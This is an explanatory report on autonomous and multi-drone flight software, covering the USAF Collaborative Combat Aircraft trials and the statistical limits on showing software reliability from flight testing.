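# Reliability and Safety of Software That Flies Several Drones and Converted Crewed Aircraft

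## How drones and autonomous aircraft are controlled by software

A drone, or uncrewed aircraft, flies with no pilot on board. A person on the ground can steer it by radio, software on the aircraft can steer it, or they can share the work. The same kind of software can fly a fighter, helicopter or cargo plane built for a pilot, once engineers have connected a computer to the controls. It can also direct several aircraft together, so that one person can give an order to the group without steering any of them.

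Engineers divide this software into layers. *Flight autonomy* keeps one aircraft stable and on its path, and handles take-off and landing. *Mission autonomy* decides where the aircraft goes and what it does to carry out a task. *Coordination* lets several aircraft act as a group by exchanging information and dividing tasks. The operator's station sits above these layers and is the console or cockpit display a person uses to give orders and watch the results. The division matters for safety because faults have different effects in each layer. A fault in flight autonomy can bring an aircraft down within seconds. Even when every aircraft is flying stably, a fault in mission autonomy can send one to the wrong place, and a coordination fault can put two in the same place.

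### The layers from the bottom up

Military manufacturers publish little about how their software works, so a research system gives a clearer view. *SwarmNxt* (Toumieh, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform for groups of small indoor drones, each weighing 660 grams and measuring 27 centimetres across.

A flight controller drives each drone's four motors. A second program, the model predictive controller, calculates the thrust and rates of turn that will keep the drone on its planned path and sends them to the flight controller as targets. It does this a hundred times a second, using the drone's current motion and equations for how the drone moves. It also corrects for a draining battery by scaling up the thrust when the drone sinks below its planned height.

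Each calculation should take at most 10 milliseconds, but the slowest took 40.4. The flight controller holds the last command until a new one arrives, so the drone can drift during a delay. Toumieh and colleagues measured a largest deviation of about 30 centimetres. To cover it, they set the path planner, one layer above flight autonomy, to keep a safety radius of 45 centimetres.

That next layer needs a map of the drone's surroundings. Four fisheye cameras feed a neural network that estimates distances about seven times a second, and the software uses these estimates to map small cubes of space as occupied, free or unknown. A planner then computes a path towards the goal for the next 1.2 seconds, in twelve steps, within limits on speed and acceleration. This is a limited form of mission autonomy, because the software decides how to reach a goal but someone else chooses the goal. A military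 aircraft needs more autonomy than this. According to *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the American company Shield AI says its Hivemind software can reroute around no-fly zones, avoid or engage obstacles and respond to unexpected conditions without human intervention, though this is the company's description of its own product and not a test result.

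Each SwarmNxt drone broadcasts its planned path to all the others, and each drone's planner avoids its neighbours' paths. Because a path lists places and times, the drones' clocks must agree, and a script checks the clocks and message delay before take-off. Each drone also has its own network domain, with a narrow bridge to the rest, so that group traffic cannot delay commands to its flight controller. The map should hold only fixed obstacles, so the software deletes whatever the cameras pick up in a box around each neighbour's reported position. If that position is wrong, the neighbour could remain in the map as a false obstacle.

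The operator has a dashboard with each drone's battery voltage, communication delay and software status, and can command one drone or all of them.

### One order, two aircraft

Suppose an operator wants two small aeroplanes, A and B, to patrol a rectangle 10 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide. The operator draws the rectangle on a map. The station turns the drawing into corner coordinates, minimum and maximum altitudes, an end time, and any places the aircraft must not enter. It sends the same data to both aircraft by radio.

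Next, A and B coordinate by sending each other their position, remaining fuel and sensor type. The software on each aircraft applies the same rule to the shared data to divide the area. With equal fuel, each gets a block of 5 by 4 kilometres. The two aircraft then confirm the split with each other, because if they had worked from different data, they could both cover one strip of ground and both miss another.

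A's mission autonomy now has to plan a path over its block, which is 4 kilometres wide and 5 kilometres long. The camera covers a strip 500 metres wide, so the aircraft needs to fly eight lanes of 5 kilometres each. That is 40 kilometres, or about 17 minutes at 40 metres per second, excluding turns. The software chooses the order of the lanes, reroutes any lane that touches a forbidden area, and sends the path to the flight autonomy as a list of positions and times. It also sends the list to B. If both aircraft would reach their shared border at the same time, a fixed priority determines which one delays its turn.

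A's flight autonomy receives positions and times, not the word "patrol". Many times a second, it compares A's actual position with its intended one and moves the control surfaces and throttle to reduce the difference. When a crosswind pushes A three metres to the right, the flight autonomy banks A slightly to the left.

Information also travels upwards. Flight autonomy reports A's actual position and speed. Mission autonomy reports finished lanes and anything the camera has found, and the station marks the area covered on the operator's map. If A finds a stranded boat and stays to circle it, A sends B a list of its unfinished lanes, and B's mission autonomy plans a longer route that includes them.

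In October 2026, a pilot flying an F-22 fighter gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet, whose onboard software interpreted and executed them, as Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. The pilot directed only one jet, so the flight did not test coordination between uncrewed aircraft. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or details of the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

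### Ways of flying many drones at once

A group of drones flying together may use all of these layers or only the lowest. In a scripted light show, designers plan every path before take-off and load each drone with its own timed file. The drones usually exchange no data in the air, so if one strays, its neighbours continue to follow their scripts.

Under remote control, a pilot makes the decisions throughout the flight and commands each turn, usually with flight autonomy to steady the aircraft. A group of drones needs roughly one pilot per drone.

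In formation flight, aircraft hold set positions relative to a leader or to one another. They need steady position data from their neighbours, but they may not have to do anything beyond keeping the formation. Hivemind flew several American military drones in formation in October 2026, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which relayed a Defense News report.

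In a team with assigned roles, the aircraft do different jobs. One might search with radar while another carries weapons and a third relays radio messages. A pilot, a ground operator or software must assign the roles, and reassign them if an aircraft drops out.

A swarm in the strict sense has no central controller. Each aircraft makes its own decisions from its sensors and its neighbours' messages, and the group's behaviour results from those decisions. Few systems fully meet this definition. In SwarmNxt, for example, the drones plan their own paths and exchange them directly, but each gets its position from motion-capture cameras in the room, relayed through one host computer. Toumieh and colleagues therefore describe the planning as "decentralized", but not the whole system. A useful test of whether a system is a swarm is to look for a single computer, radio link or navigation signal whose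 loss would stop every aircraft.

### Written rules and learned components

Software in any layer can follow rules that people wrote, or it can include a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training. SwarmNxt has both, including a rule-based program that lands a drone if the drone leaves a set zone or if the uncertainty about its position passes a threshold. An engineer can read that rule and work out what the program will do in every case the rule covers.

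The distance-estimating network has 26.5 million adjustable numbers, set by training rather than by a programmer. It takes a pair of small images and estimates the distance at every pixel, with an average error of about 10 centimetres at a distance of 2 metres. An engineer cannot tell from reading those 26.5 million numbers which scenes will produce a bad estimate, so the researchers added written rules around the network. The software enlarges every obstacle by a margin. It also keeps a score for each cube of the map, which rises when an observation finds the cube occupied and falls when one finds it clear. It treats the cube as occupied only when the score is above 1 and as free only when it is below −1. These rules reduce the effect of occasional errors but protect less well against an error that repeats from frame to frame. The size of the worst error also cannot be determined from the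 10-centimetre average.

Software can be autonomous or adaptive without using machine learning. The SwarmNxt controller, for example, changes its thrust scaling as the battery drains, but it uses a fixed formula, so it counts as rule-based. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a commercial or military product uses machine learning. Shield AI's Hivemind and its rival, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick, are both mission autonomy software. In its February and June 2026 announcements about them, the Air Force did not state how much of either came from training.

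### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme

Those two products belong to the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. The jets are meant to extend a fighter's sensors and weapons and take on risks its pilot would otherwise face. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) lists reconnaissance, strike, electronic warfare and decoy flights among the planned roles. General Atomics built the YFQ-42A (Vengeance) test aircraft, and Anduril built the YFQ-44A (Fury). The Y marks a prototype, and the production versions drop it.

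The Air Force buys the mission autonomy separately from the aircraft. This is possible because of the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for mission autonomy software that every supplier must follow. In general, such an interface defines which messages the mission autonomy and the aircraft exchange, and in what format. The mission autonomy requests a route, height or sensor setting, and the aircraft reports its position, fuel state and sensor findings. One company's mission autonomy can then run on another company's airframe, while the airframe's own flight autonomy keeps flying it. For example, DefenseScoop reported in *Air Force begins testing mission autonomy package for CCA prototypes* that General Atomics used A-GRA to connect the Sidekick mission autonomy software to the YFQ-42A's flight control system.

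The U.S. Air Force paired Sidekick software with the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's Hivemind with the YFQ-44A, and in February 2026 it presented the pairings as proof that software can be separated from the airframe. The evidence at that date did not fully support this claim, because each product was paired with only one airframe and the announcement reported no swap between them. *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) also stated that both software companies had started flight testing. Sidekick had controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours, but Shield AI said a day later that it expected to begin flights on the YFQ-44A "in the coming months", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Hivemind had already run on other aircraft, including a target drone and a helicopter, which is better evidence that mission autonomy software can move between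 airframes, though it does not test the Air Force's open architecture standard.

Software that uses a common interface still needs testing on each new airframe. The 45-centimetre safety radius in SwarmNxt, for example, came from measurements of how closely its drone follows a path with its particular controller. A planner moved to a heavier or faster aircraft would exchange the same messages but need a different radius.

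Production has begun. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded both manufacturers contracts for a combined total of at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force said that the crash of a YFQ-42A in April had not affected its choice of two firms. The price is classified, but the stated goal is about a third of the price of an F-35, or less than roughly $30 million per aircraft. The long-term plan is for about 1,000 aircraft. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the first Fury built in Ohio had left Anduril's production line by 31 July.

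The funding and the software are less settled. General Atomics said on 30 November that it was building its aircraft with company funds "as the government's funding plans mature" (*GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA*, 2026). The Air Force has asked for $996.5 million for the programme in fiscal 2027 and another $150 million for advance procurement. This was its first request to buy the aircraft as well as develop them (Military Times, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, 2026). In mid-November the Senate's defence spending bill was still a committee proposal, and the government was running on a stopgap budget due to expire on 11 December (The Vanguard USA, *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*, 2026). By 1 December both types of aircraft had fired a missile in tests and were due to join an exercise that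 month (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026).

Factories are already building airframes, but the U.S. Air Force has not yet chosen whose mission autonomy, the software that determines what an aircraft does, most of them will carry. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* reports that the Air Force named a pool of six suppliers and funded three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, for the first of two six-month rounds of competition. The Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027, and it will pay the full licence fee only for software that meets its users' needs.

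### Civil uses

Civil operators use drones for light shows, crop spraying, inspection and parcel delivery, and several companies are developing cargo aircraft that fly without a pilot. Toumieh and colleagues consider search and rescue, where a group of drones could survey a disaster site or map a collapsed building faster than one drone could. Rescue teams would need a group that keeps working after losing a drone and that people without robotics training can operate.

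## What reliability means and how many flight hours it takes to show it

*Reliability* is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. A drone with a reliability of 99% over a two-hour flight in light wind will complete, on average, 99 of every 100 such flights. The percentage means little unless the flight time and wind conditions are given with it.

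The *failure rate* is the average number of failures per flight hour. If the rate stays constant at λ, the probability of flying t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). At one failure per 1,000 hours, a two-hour flight has a reliability of 99.8%.

A failure rate per hour suits software that steers an aircraft continuously. For a system that acts only in an emergency, such as a drone's parachute release, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends the probability of failure on demand. It suggests a rate per flight for flight control, because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

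The "stated conditions" make up the *operational profile*, which is the set of conditions a system will meet in use and how often it will meet each. Suppose a drone fails once per 10,000 hours in clear air and once per 100 hours in fog. With the same software, an operator who meets fog 1% of the time will see about one failure per 5,000 hours, while one who meets it 20% of the time will see about one per 480 hours.

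### Reliability, safety, capability and availability

*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. A survey drone that lands in the nearest empty field whenever its camera blurs may finish only half its surveys. It is unreliable, but it is safe as long as the fields really are empty.

*Capability* is what a system can do when it works. One flight in which a drone finds a swimmer at night is enough to show a capability, but it gives almost no information about how often the drone would miss a swimmer.

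*Availability* is the share of time a system is ready for use. A drone that never fails in the air but spends three days out of four in the workshop has an availability of 25%.

### When a safe landing is still a failure

Suppose a drone is ordered to search the western half of an area, but it searches the eastern half and lands safely. Its flight autonomy worked, but its mission autonomy failed. Before the flight, testers therefore have to write down which function they are testing and what counts as a failure. If they decide afterwards, they may be tempted to count every safe landing as a success.

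A good log has separate counts for all task failures and for failures that could have hurt someone. Searching the wrong area counts only as a task failure, unless it could have hurt someone, for example because a helicopter was working there. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, note that claims about reliability and safety need the same statistical reasoning, applied to different events.

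It is harder to judge whether software would have failed when someone or something intervenes. If an operator takes over and lands the drone, nobody sees what the software would have done. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses this problem for a safety monitor that either allows a driverless car's next manoeuvre or steps in. If the monitor brakes and the car stops safely, that does not prove the car needed to brake. An assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation, and the answer depends on the simulation's model.

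The type of failure matters too, because a needless landing only cuts a drone's flight short, while a missed obstacle may destroy the aircraft. In Salako and Muhammad's illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor steps in twice without need and misses two real dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor couldn't tell how many were of each type. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can end up with a dangerously optimistic claim.

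### What a run of hours without failure can show

Suppose a fleet flies T hours without a failure. To work out what this shows about the failure rate, assume that the rate λ is constant, that the outcome of one hour does not affect the next, and that the test conditions match the operational profile. The probability of T hours without failure is then e^(−λT), so a high rate makes a long clean run unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which the probability of a clean run falls to 5%:

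e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, and λ ≈ 3/T.

If one failure occurs, the calculation uses the probability of seeing at most one:

e^(−λT) × (1 + λT) = 0.05, so λT ≈ 4.7, and λ ≈ 4.7/T.

One failure therefore raises the limit by 58%. To bring it back to its previous value, the testers must extend the total flying time by 58% without another failure.

As Zhao and colleagues explain, the "95%" means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of a clean run would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower.

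If a fleet of 20 aircraft each fly 1,000 hours in a year without a failure, T is 20,000 hours and the limit is 3/20,000, or 1.5 failures per 10,000 hours. At that rate, the fleet would average three failures a year but still have a 5% chance of a year with none. Sidekick had controlled a YFQ-42A for a little over four hours by February 2026. Even if nothing went wrong in that time, the limit would be about 0.75 failures per hour.

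| Failure rate to be shown, per hour | Hours needed with no failure | Hours needed with one failure | Time for the 20 aircraft with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 18 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 150 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 150,000 years |

The same calculation applies to driverless cars, but their target is easier to meet. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Their combined driving time would be 11 million hours, less than half a per cent of the 3 billion hours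 in the bottom row of the table.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

A target of one in a billion is strict because large fleets fly a great many hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite it as the figure for catastrophic failures in civil airliners, and note that a system that just meets it still has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner has many such systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

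In 1993 they argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that complex software meets such a target. Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their shared argument has four premises.

1. Statistics can describe software failures. Software does not wear out, and a program given the same input in the same internal state will produce the same output. But the world supplies inputs in an unpredictable order, and some of them trigger design faults. Seen from outside, failures therefore arrive at random.

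2. Some software has to be extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli put the usual requirement for life-critical systems at a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion, for a flight of one to ten hours.

3. Direct testing takes at least about as long as the interval between failures that it is meant to show. A failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. One test unit would take over a million years to produce a single failure, and 10,000 units would take 114 years.

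4. Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the wait enough. Testers find the most frequent faults first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the software less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total test time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extended the trend of another program's repairs down to their target and found that the testers would have to remove 23 faults. Finding the last of these would take 340,000 years.

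Testing before the software enters service therefore cannot show that it meets the target, although the software may in fact meet it. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. That record came from many copies in real use, so engineers could not have had it before the switches went into service.

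In their model of complete ignorance about a program, one that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failure.

A bigger fleet would gather the hours sooner, but if thousands of drones fly over towns to collect the evidence, the people below carry the risk before anyone knows how large it is. The same issue came up with cars. In a mailing-list exchange, Derek Jones objected that RAND's assumption of 100 test cars was arbitrary. He calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day could cover in 14 years a distance that would take RAND's fleet 400 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the RAND study was about whether to allow mass operation in the first place, and that records from a large fleet in service are evidence on a different question.

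### Adding evidence from before the first flight

The 3/T limit depends only on the hours flown. An engineering team usually has other reasons for confidence, such as careful design, simulation and mathematical checks of the simpler parts. Bayesian inference can combine these with the flight results. An assessor uses them to assign a probability to each possible failure rate before the tests, then updates these probabilities with the results.

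The starting probabilities, known as the prior, are hard to choose. Few assessors can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, and when the tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the software meets the developers' goal. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the lowest final confidence.

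Suppose an operator needs to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 per hour, and the developers aimed for 1 in a million. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the software meets the developers' goal, the worst-case prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at that goal and 10% just above the required limit, where failure-free flying is least able to distinguish a bad system from a good one. Raising confidence from 90% to 95% means raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of about 2.1. That takes about 7,500 hours without a failure, compared with 30,000 for the 3/T limit. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds must rise by a factor of 171, which takes about 52,000 hours.

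Zhao, Robu and colleagues found the same pattern when they reworked the RAND figures in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). RAND's 275 million miles fell to 69 million for an assessor who started out 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rose to 476 million for one who started out 10% confident. The comparison is imperfect because Bayesian confidence is a probability about the failure rate itself and RAND's is not.

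The method helps much less with a target of one in a billion. With a goal a hundred times stricter and the same 90% starting confidence, the fleet would still need about 750 million hours without failure. An assessor who started with 95% confidence would need no flying, but the claim would rest entirely on evidence from before the first flight. Zhao and colleagues point out that no amount of testing will support a failure rate lower than the developers' goal, because the prior gives no grounds for one.

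The dispute is then about where the starting confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues would base it on the fraction of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that turned out to be free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini show why such a record seldom gives very strong confidence. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an assessor who knows nothing else about it can put the chance of another success at only 11 in 12. Strong confidence is even harder to justify for learned components, because engineers cannot yet prove that the components' design is correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing the confidence instead from simple backup systems that don't use machine learning.

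*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the technique to calculate the worst-case probability that software will run without failure, which is closer to what an operator planning a season of flights wants to know.

### Accepting a lower target

Butler and Finelli saw two options, accepting a lower reliability target or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and found neither very appealing. They were writing about systems on which lives depend, but a lower target is easier to defend for a drone with nobody on board, flying over empty land.

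Suppose a drone crashes once per 10,000 hours. Over a desert where one crash in 1,000 hits a person, it would hit someone once per 10 million hours. Over a town where one crash in ten hits a person, it would hit someone once per 100,000 hours. The software is equally reliable in both places, but the risk to people is 100 times higher over the town. The fleet of 20 could show a crash rate of one per 10,000 hours in 18 months.

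Zhao and colleagues work out a comparable case for vehicles that inspect offshore rigs. With a strong prior, fewer than 1,000 miles without failure are enough to show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per mile. RAND's method needs two to three times as many, which is still feasible. According to Littlewood and Strigini, military systems also often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because sophisticated technology for defending against an enemy can conflict with keeping the design simple to protect against faults.

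However, if the safety case for a lower target depends on the drone staying over the desert, the software that keeps it there has to meet the stricter target. Flying over empty land also doesn't reduce the harm from a weapon that the drone sends to the wrong place. A loss rate that is safe enough can still be expensive, since the fleet of 20 would lose two aircraft a year.

### Redundant software

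Redundancy works well for hardware. Three separate computers with separate power supplies are unlikely to break down in the same second, so if one fails, the other two can outvote it. Engineers have tried to apply this to software by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority result.

If each of three versions of a program fails on one run in a million, and the versions fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one run per second, this is about one system failure per 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the system's failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

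Experiments have provided evidence against independence. In the best known, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail too. For instance, crossing power lines at dusk could be difficult for any obstacle-avoidance program.

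Testing also cannot show whether versions of a program fail independently when the required reliability is very high. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once per 100,000 hours and fail together once per 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate about 3 system failures per 10 billion hours, which is several hundred times too low.

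Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report clear evidence that using different versions of a program can be expected to improve somewhat on a single version. A more promising arrangement pairs a complex program with a second one so simple that it may contain no faults. If the complex program fails on one demand in 10,000, and an assessor puts the chance that the simple one has a fault at one in 100, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most about one in a million, provided the doubts about the two are unrelated. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the resulting formula as one that any engineer can calculate, but the one-in-100 figure is hard to justify.

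### Ten flights of one scenario

Suppose a company flies the same demonstration ten times without a failure. Each time, a drone takes off from the same airfield at noon in light wind, searches the same rectangle for two hours and lands. The 3/T limit for these 20 hours is 0.15 failures per hour. If we count flights instead of hours, the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure is 26% per flight. Even these loose limits depend on all three assumptions behind the formula.

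The flights are hardly independent. If the software meets almost the same inputs each time, the result of the first flight largely determines the results of the other nine. In the extreme case, the ten flights count as only one test, and the upper limit on the probability of failure after one success is 95%.

The ten flights also don't represent how the drone is used. If noon flights in light wind make up 40% of the operational profile, the company has no evidence about the other 60%. Anyone who assumes nothing about those other flights has to allow that all of them could fail, which puts the upper limit on the overall failure probability at about 70%, even if the ten flights were independent.

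The failure rate may not be constant within a flight. A program that slowly fills its memory could run well for two hours and fail in the ninth. One 20-hour flight might expose that fault, but it would test only one take-off and one landing. A software update between flights would also change the rate.

More successful tests can even reduce confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyses an assessor who starts out 75% confident that the software meets the developers' goal but suspects that test results may be linked. As successes accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the software meets the required limit first rises and then falls. A very long run without failures could mean that the system is reliable, but it could also mean that the tests are too easy or that the checking procedure misses failures. In some cases the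 assessor is more confident after a few isolated failures than after none, because the failures are evidence that the results do not simply repeat.

The remedy is to choose test scenarios at random, giving each the same probability as it has in real use. Ten flights chosen this way would justify the 26% limit. Strigini accepts that the assumptions are wrong to some degree for most real test programmes, but he still finds the calculation useful as a best case. Even if every assumption held, 20 hours without a failure could not justify a limit below 0.15 failures per hour, so a company that claimed 1 in 10,000 would have to rely on other evidence.

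## What trials of coordinated aircraft have shown

A *demonstration* is meant to show that a function can work, so a single success is enough. A *test* is meant to find out how often the function fails and in what conditions. Testers therefore have to write down beforehand what will count as a failure, choose conditions that resemble real use, and report every attempt, including those in which a person took over.

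Hivemind completed every required "test point" on its first flight aboard a YFQ-44A in February 2026, according to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026). A test point is a planned manoeuvre or flight condition at which engineers collect data. The result means that each planned item worked that day, but one flight can't show how often the same items would fail over a hundred flights.

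Most of the public record on coordinated flight consists of demonstrations, often described only by the company that supplied the software, which can choose which flights to announce. Crashes also tend to become public because a lost aircraft is hard to overlook. Less serious events, such as an abandoned flight or a pilot taking over, usually stay private, so counting announcements can't give a success rate.

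### Real drones against simulated opponents

On 11 December 2025, the US Navy flew two BQM-177A target drones under Hivemind's control at Point Mugu Sea Range in California. The BQM-177A is a fast jet, built by Kratos, that normally imitates a cruise missile attacking a ship. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) describes a scenario in which the two drones were the only real aircraft. A virtual F/A-18 fighter led the mission and directed the drones to defend set patrol positions. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter those areas, the drones responded as ordered.

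This was a live-virtual-constructive test, which mixes real aircraft, simulators operated by people and computer-generated aircraft. In such a test, a "virtual" fighter is a simulator flown by a person, though neither the Navy nor the company said who flew this one. The autonomous aircraft also had a remote-control operator. Veronica Wesson, a Navy official, called the test the team's first mission by a fully autonomous aircraft beyond its operator's sight.

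The team had prepared for this with a simpler flight in August. That flight checked the handover of control, communication between onboard systems, and the new flight control software, according to Defense Daily's *Shield AI Flies Hivemind Autonomy Pilot Software On Airbus, Kratos Target Drones*. Testing in stages like this is good practice because a fault in the handover is easier to find before a second aircraft and two opponents complicate the flight.

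The December flight exposed the software to real wind, engines and delays between a command and a jet's response, but the enemy was simulated. A drone facing a real opponent has to find it with a sensor, which can miss it or report the wrong position. The Navy did not state what information the drones received. If the simulation sent them the enemy's position directly, the flight did not include these sensor errors.

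The Navy also did not report how long the drones flew, how many attempts they made, how far apart they stayed, whether anyone intervened or whether the simulated enemy got through. Shield AI (2026) described the flight as the final event of a months-long test campaign and gave none of these details. In the same announcement, one of its vice presidents called Hivemind "low-risk". A successful flight can't support that description without a count of attempts and failures.

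Other trials with simulated opponents or early versions of the software also involved two aircraft. In 2024, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two Kratos Firejet drones, which exchanged messages in the air and did all their computing on board. Brandon Tseng, the company's president, said that budget and test objectives had limited the flight to two, but that "it could have been 4, 8, 16, 32". A flight with two aircraft does not test whether 32 could avoid collisions and communicate reliably, though the code may well accept any number. Two aircraft form only one pair that could collide or miscommunicate, while 32 form 496 pairs and all share the same radio channels.

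Mitsubishi Heavy Industries flight-tested Hivemind on two 20-kilogram drones in Japan in November and December 2025. FlightGlobal's *MHI, Shield AI complete autonomous flight tests in Japan* reports that the drones tracked a virtual aircraft with "coordinated motions", but does not make clear whether both were in the air at the same time.

### Combat drones in formation

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft first flew in formation under Hivemind on 26 October 2026. They also practised tactics against aircraft too far away to see (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The claim comes from Shield AI, which counts the flight as one of two firsts in three weeks (Defense Daily, *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*). The other was the F-22 pilot's directives to a single drone.

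UA.News noted that Shield AI did not give the number or models of the aircraft. The outlet's report also omits whether the opponents were real, what people did during the flight, and whether any drone left the formation.

The missing aircraft count matters because two aircraft can hold a formation with one exchange of positions, while with four the software may also have to divide the opponents between them and close a gap when one drops out. The models matter because a formation that included a YFQ-42A would have shown Hivemind working on a second airframe in the programme, which the pairings announced in February did not. Without these details, the flight is evidence only that Hivemind can coordinate some number of these aircraft.

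The Air Force awarded Shield AI a production contract for Hivemind on 17 June, four months before this first formation flight (Shield AI, 2026). It must therefore have judged the software's ability to coordinate CCAs from flights by single CCAs, trials on other aircraft and simulation. Those results are a reasonable basis for choosing a supplier for further development, but they are weaker evidence that the software is ready for service.

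The company expects the Air Force will eventually fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News. Engineers could then repair a fault within hours. But each update would change the software tested in earlier flights, so someone would have to show every night that the repair had not broken anything else.

These aircraft have also begun flying with crewed fighters. In September, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) described increasingly realistic demonstrations, with the actual teaming trials still to come. That month, an officer of the unit that operates the drones said they had not yet done a large-force exercise "for real". Two drones of each type have since flown to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first such exercise, according to *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise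 in Florida* (UA.News, citing The War Zone).

### Dividing a task between different aircraft

In a trial in Oklahoma reported in June 2026, Hivemind flew a Shield AI V-BAT together with several Hornet drones from the European company Destinus. The V-BAT takes off and lands vertically and can stay in the air for long periods, while the Hornet is built for speed. According to Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma*, the V-BAT relayed radio messages between the ground station and the Hornets, which flew in formation. Operators loaded a plan into each aircraft before launch. During the flight, Hivemind received changes to the mission and adjusted the paths of the whole group.

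The trial adds to the Navy's because the aircraft differed in speed, purpose and radio equipment. However, Defence Blog gives neither the date of the flight nor the number of Hornets, and it reports no failures or interventions. It presents the replanning as proof that a group can redistribute its tasks without human intervention. The software may have calculated the new plan by itself, but Defence Blog does not identify who or what sent the new instructions. If a person on the ground decided on each change, the trial showed only that the software could carry out new orders, not that it could decide what to do when circumstances change.

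Defence Blog says the relay is meant to keep the group connected when an enemy jams the direct radio link, but it does not report any jamming during the flight. It also does not mention a trial in which the V-BAT dropped out, which would have shown whether the Hornets could carry on without their relay.

Honeywell Aerospace demonstrated a different division of labour on 8 October 2026, with two aircraft near Phoenix, Arizona (location from Comoglio, 2026, *Honeywell Aerospace and Shield AI Complete Autonomous ISR Mission*). A scout found, identified and tracked a target using a detection model that Honeywell had trained. The scout passed the information to a second aircraft, which flew to the target, delivered a payload and returned to base with the scout. *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks* (Terrill, 2026) does not mention who chose the target, whether a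 person approved the delivery, or how often the model had missed targets or reported false ones. Both aircraft were real, but the public description doesn't make clear how closely the target resembled those the scout would meet in use.

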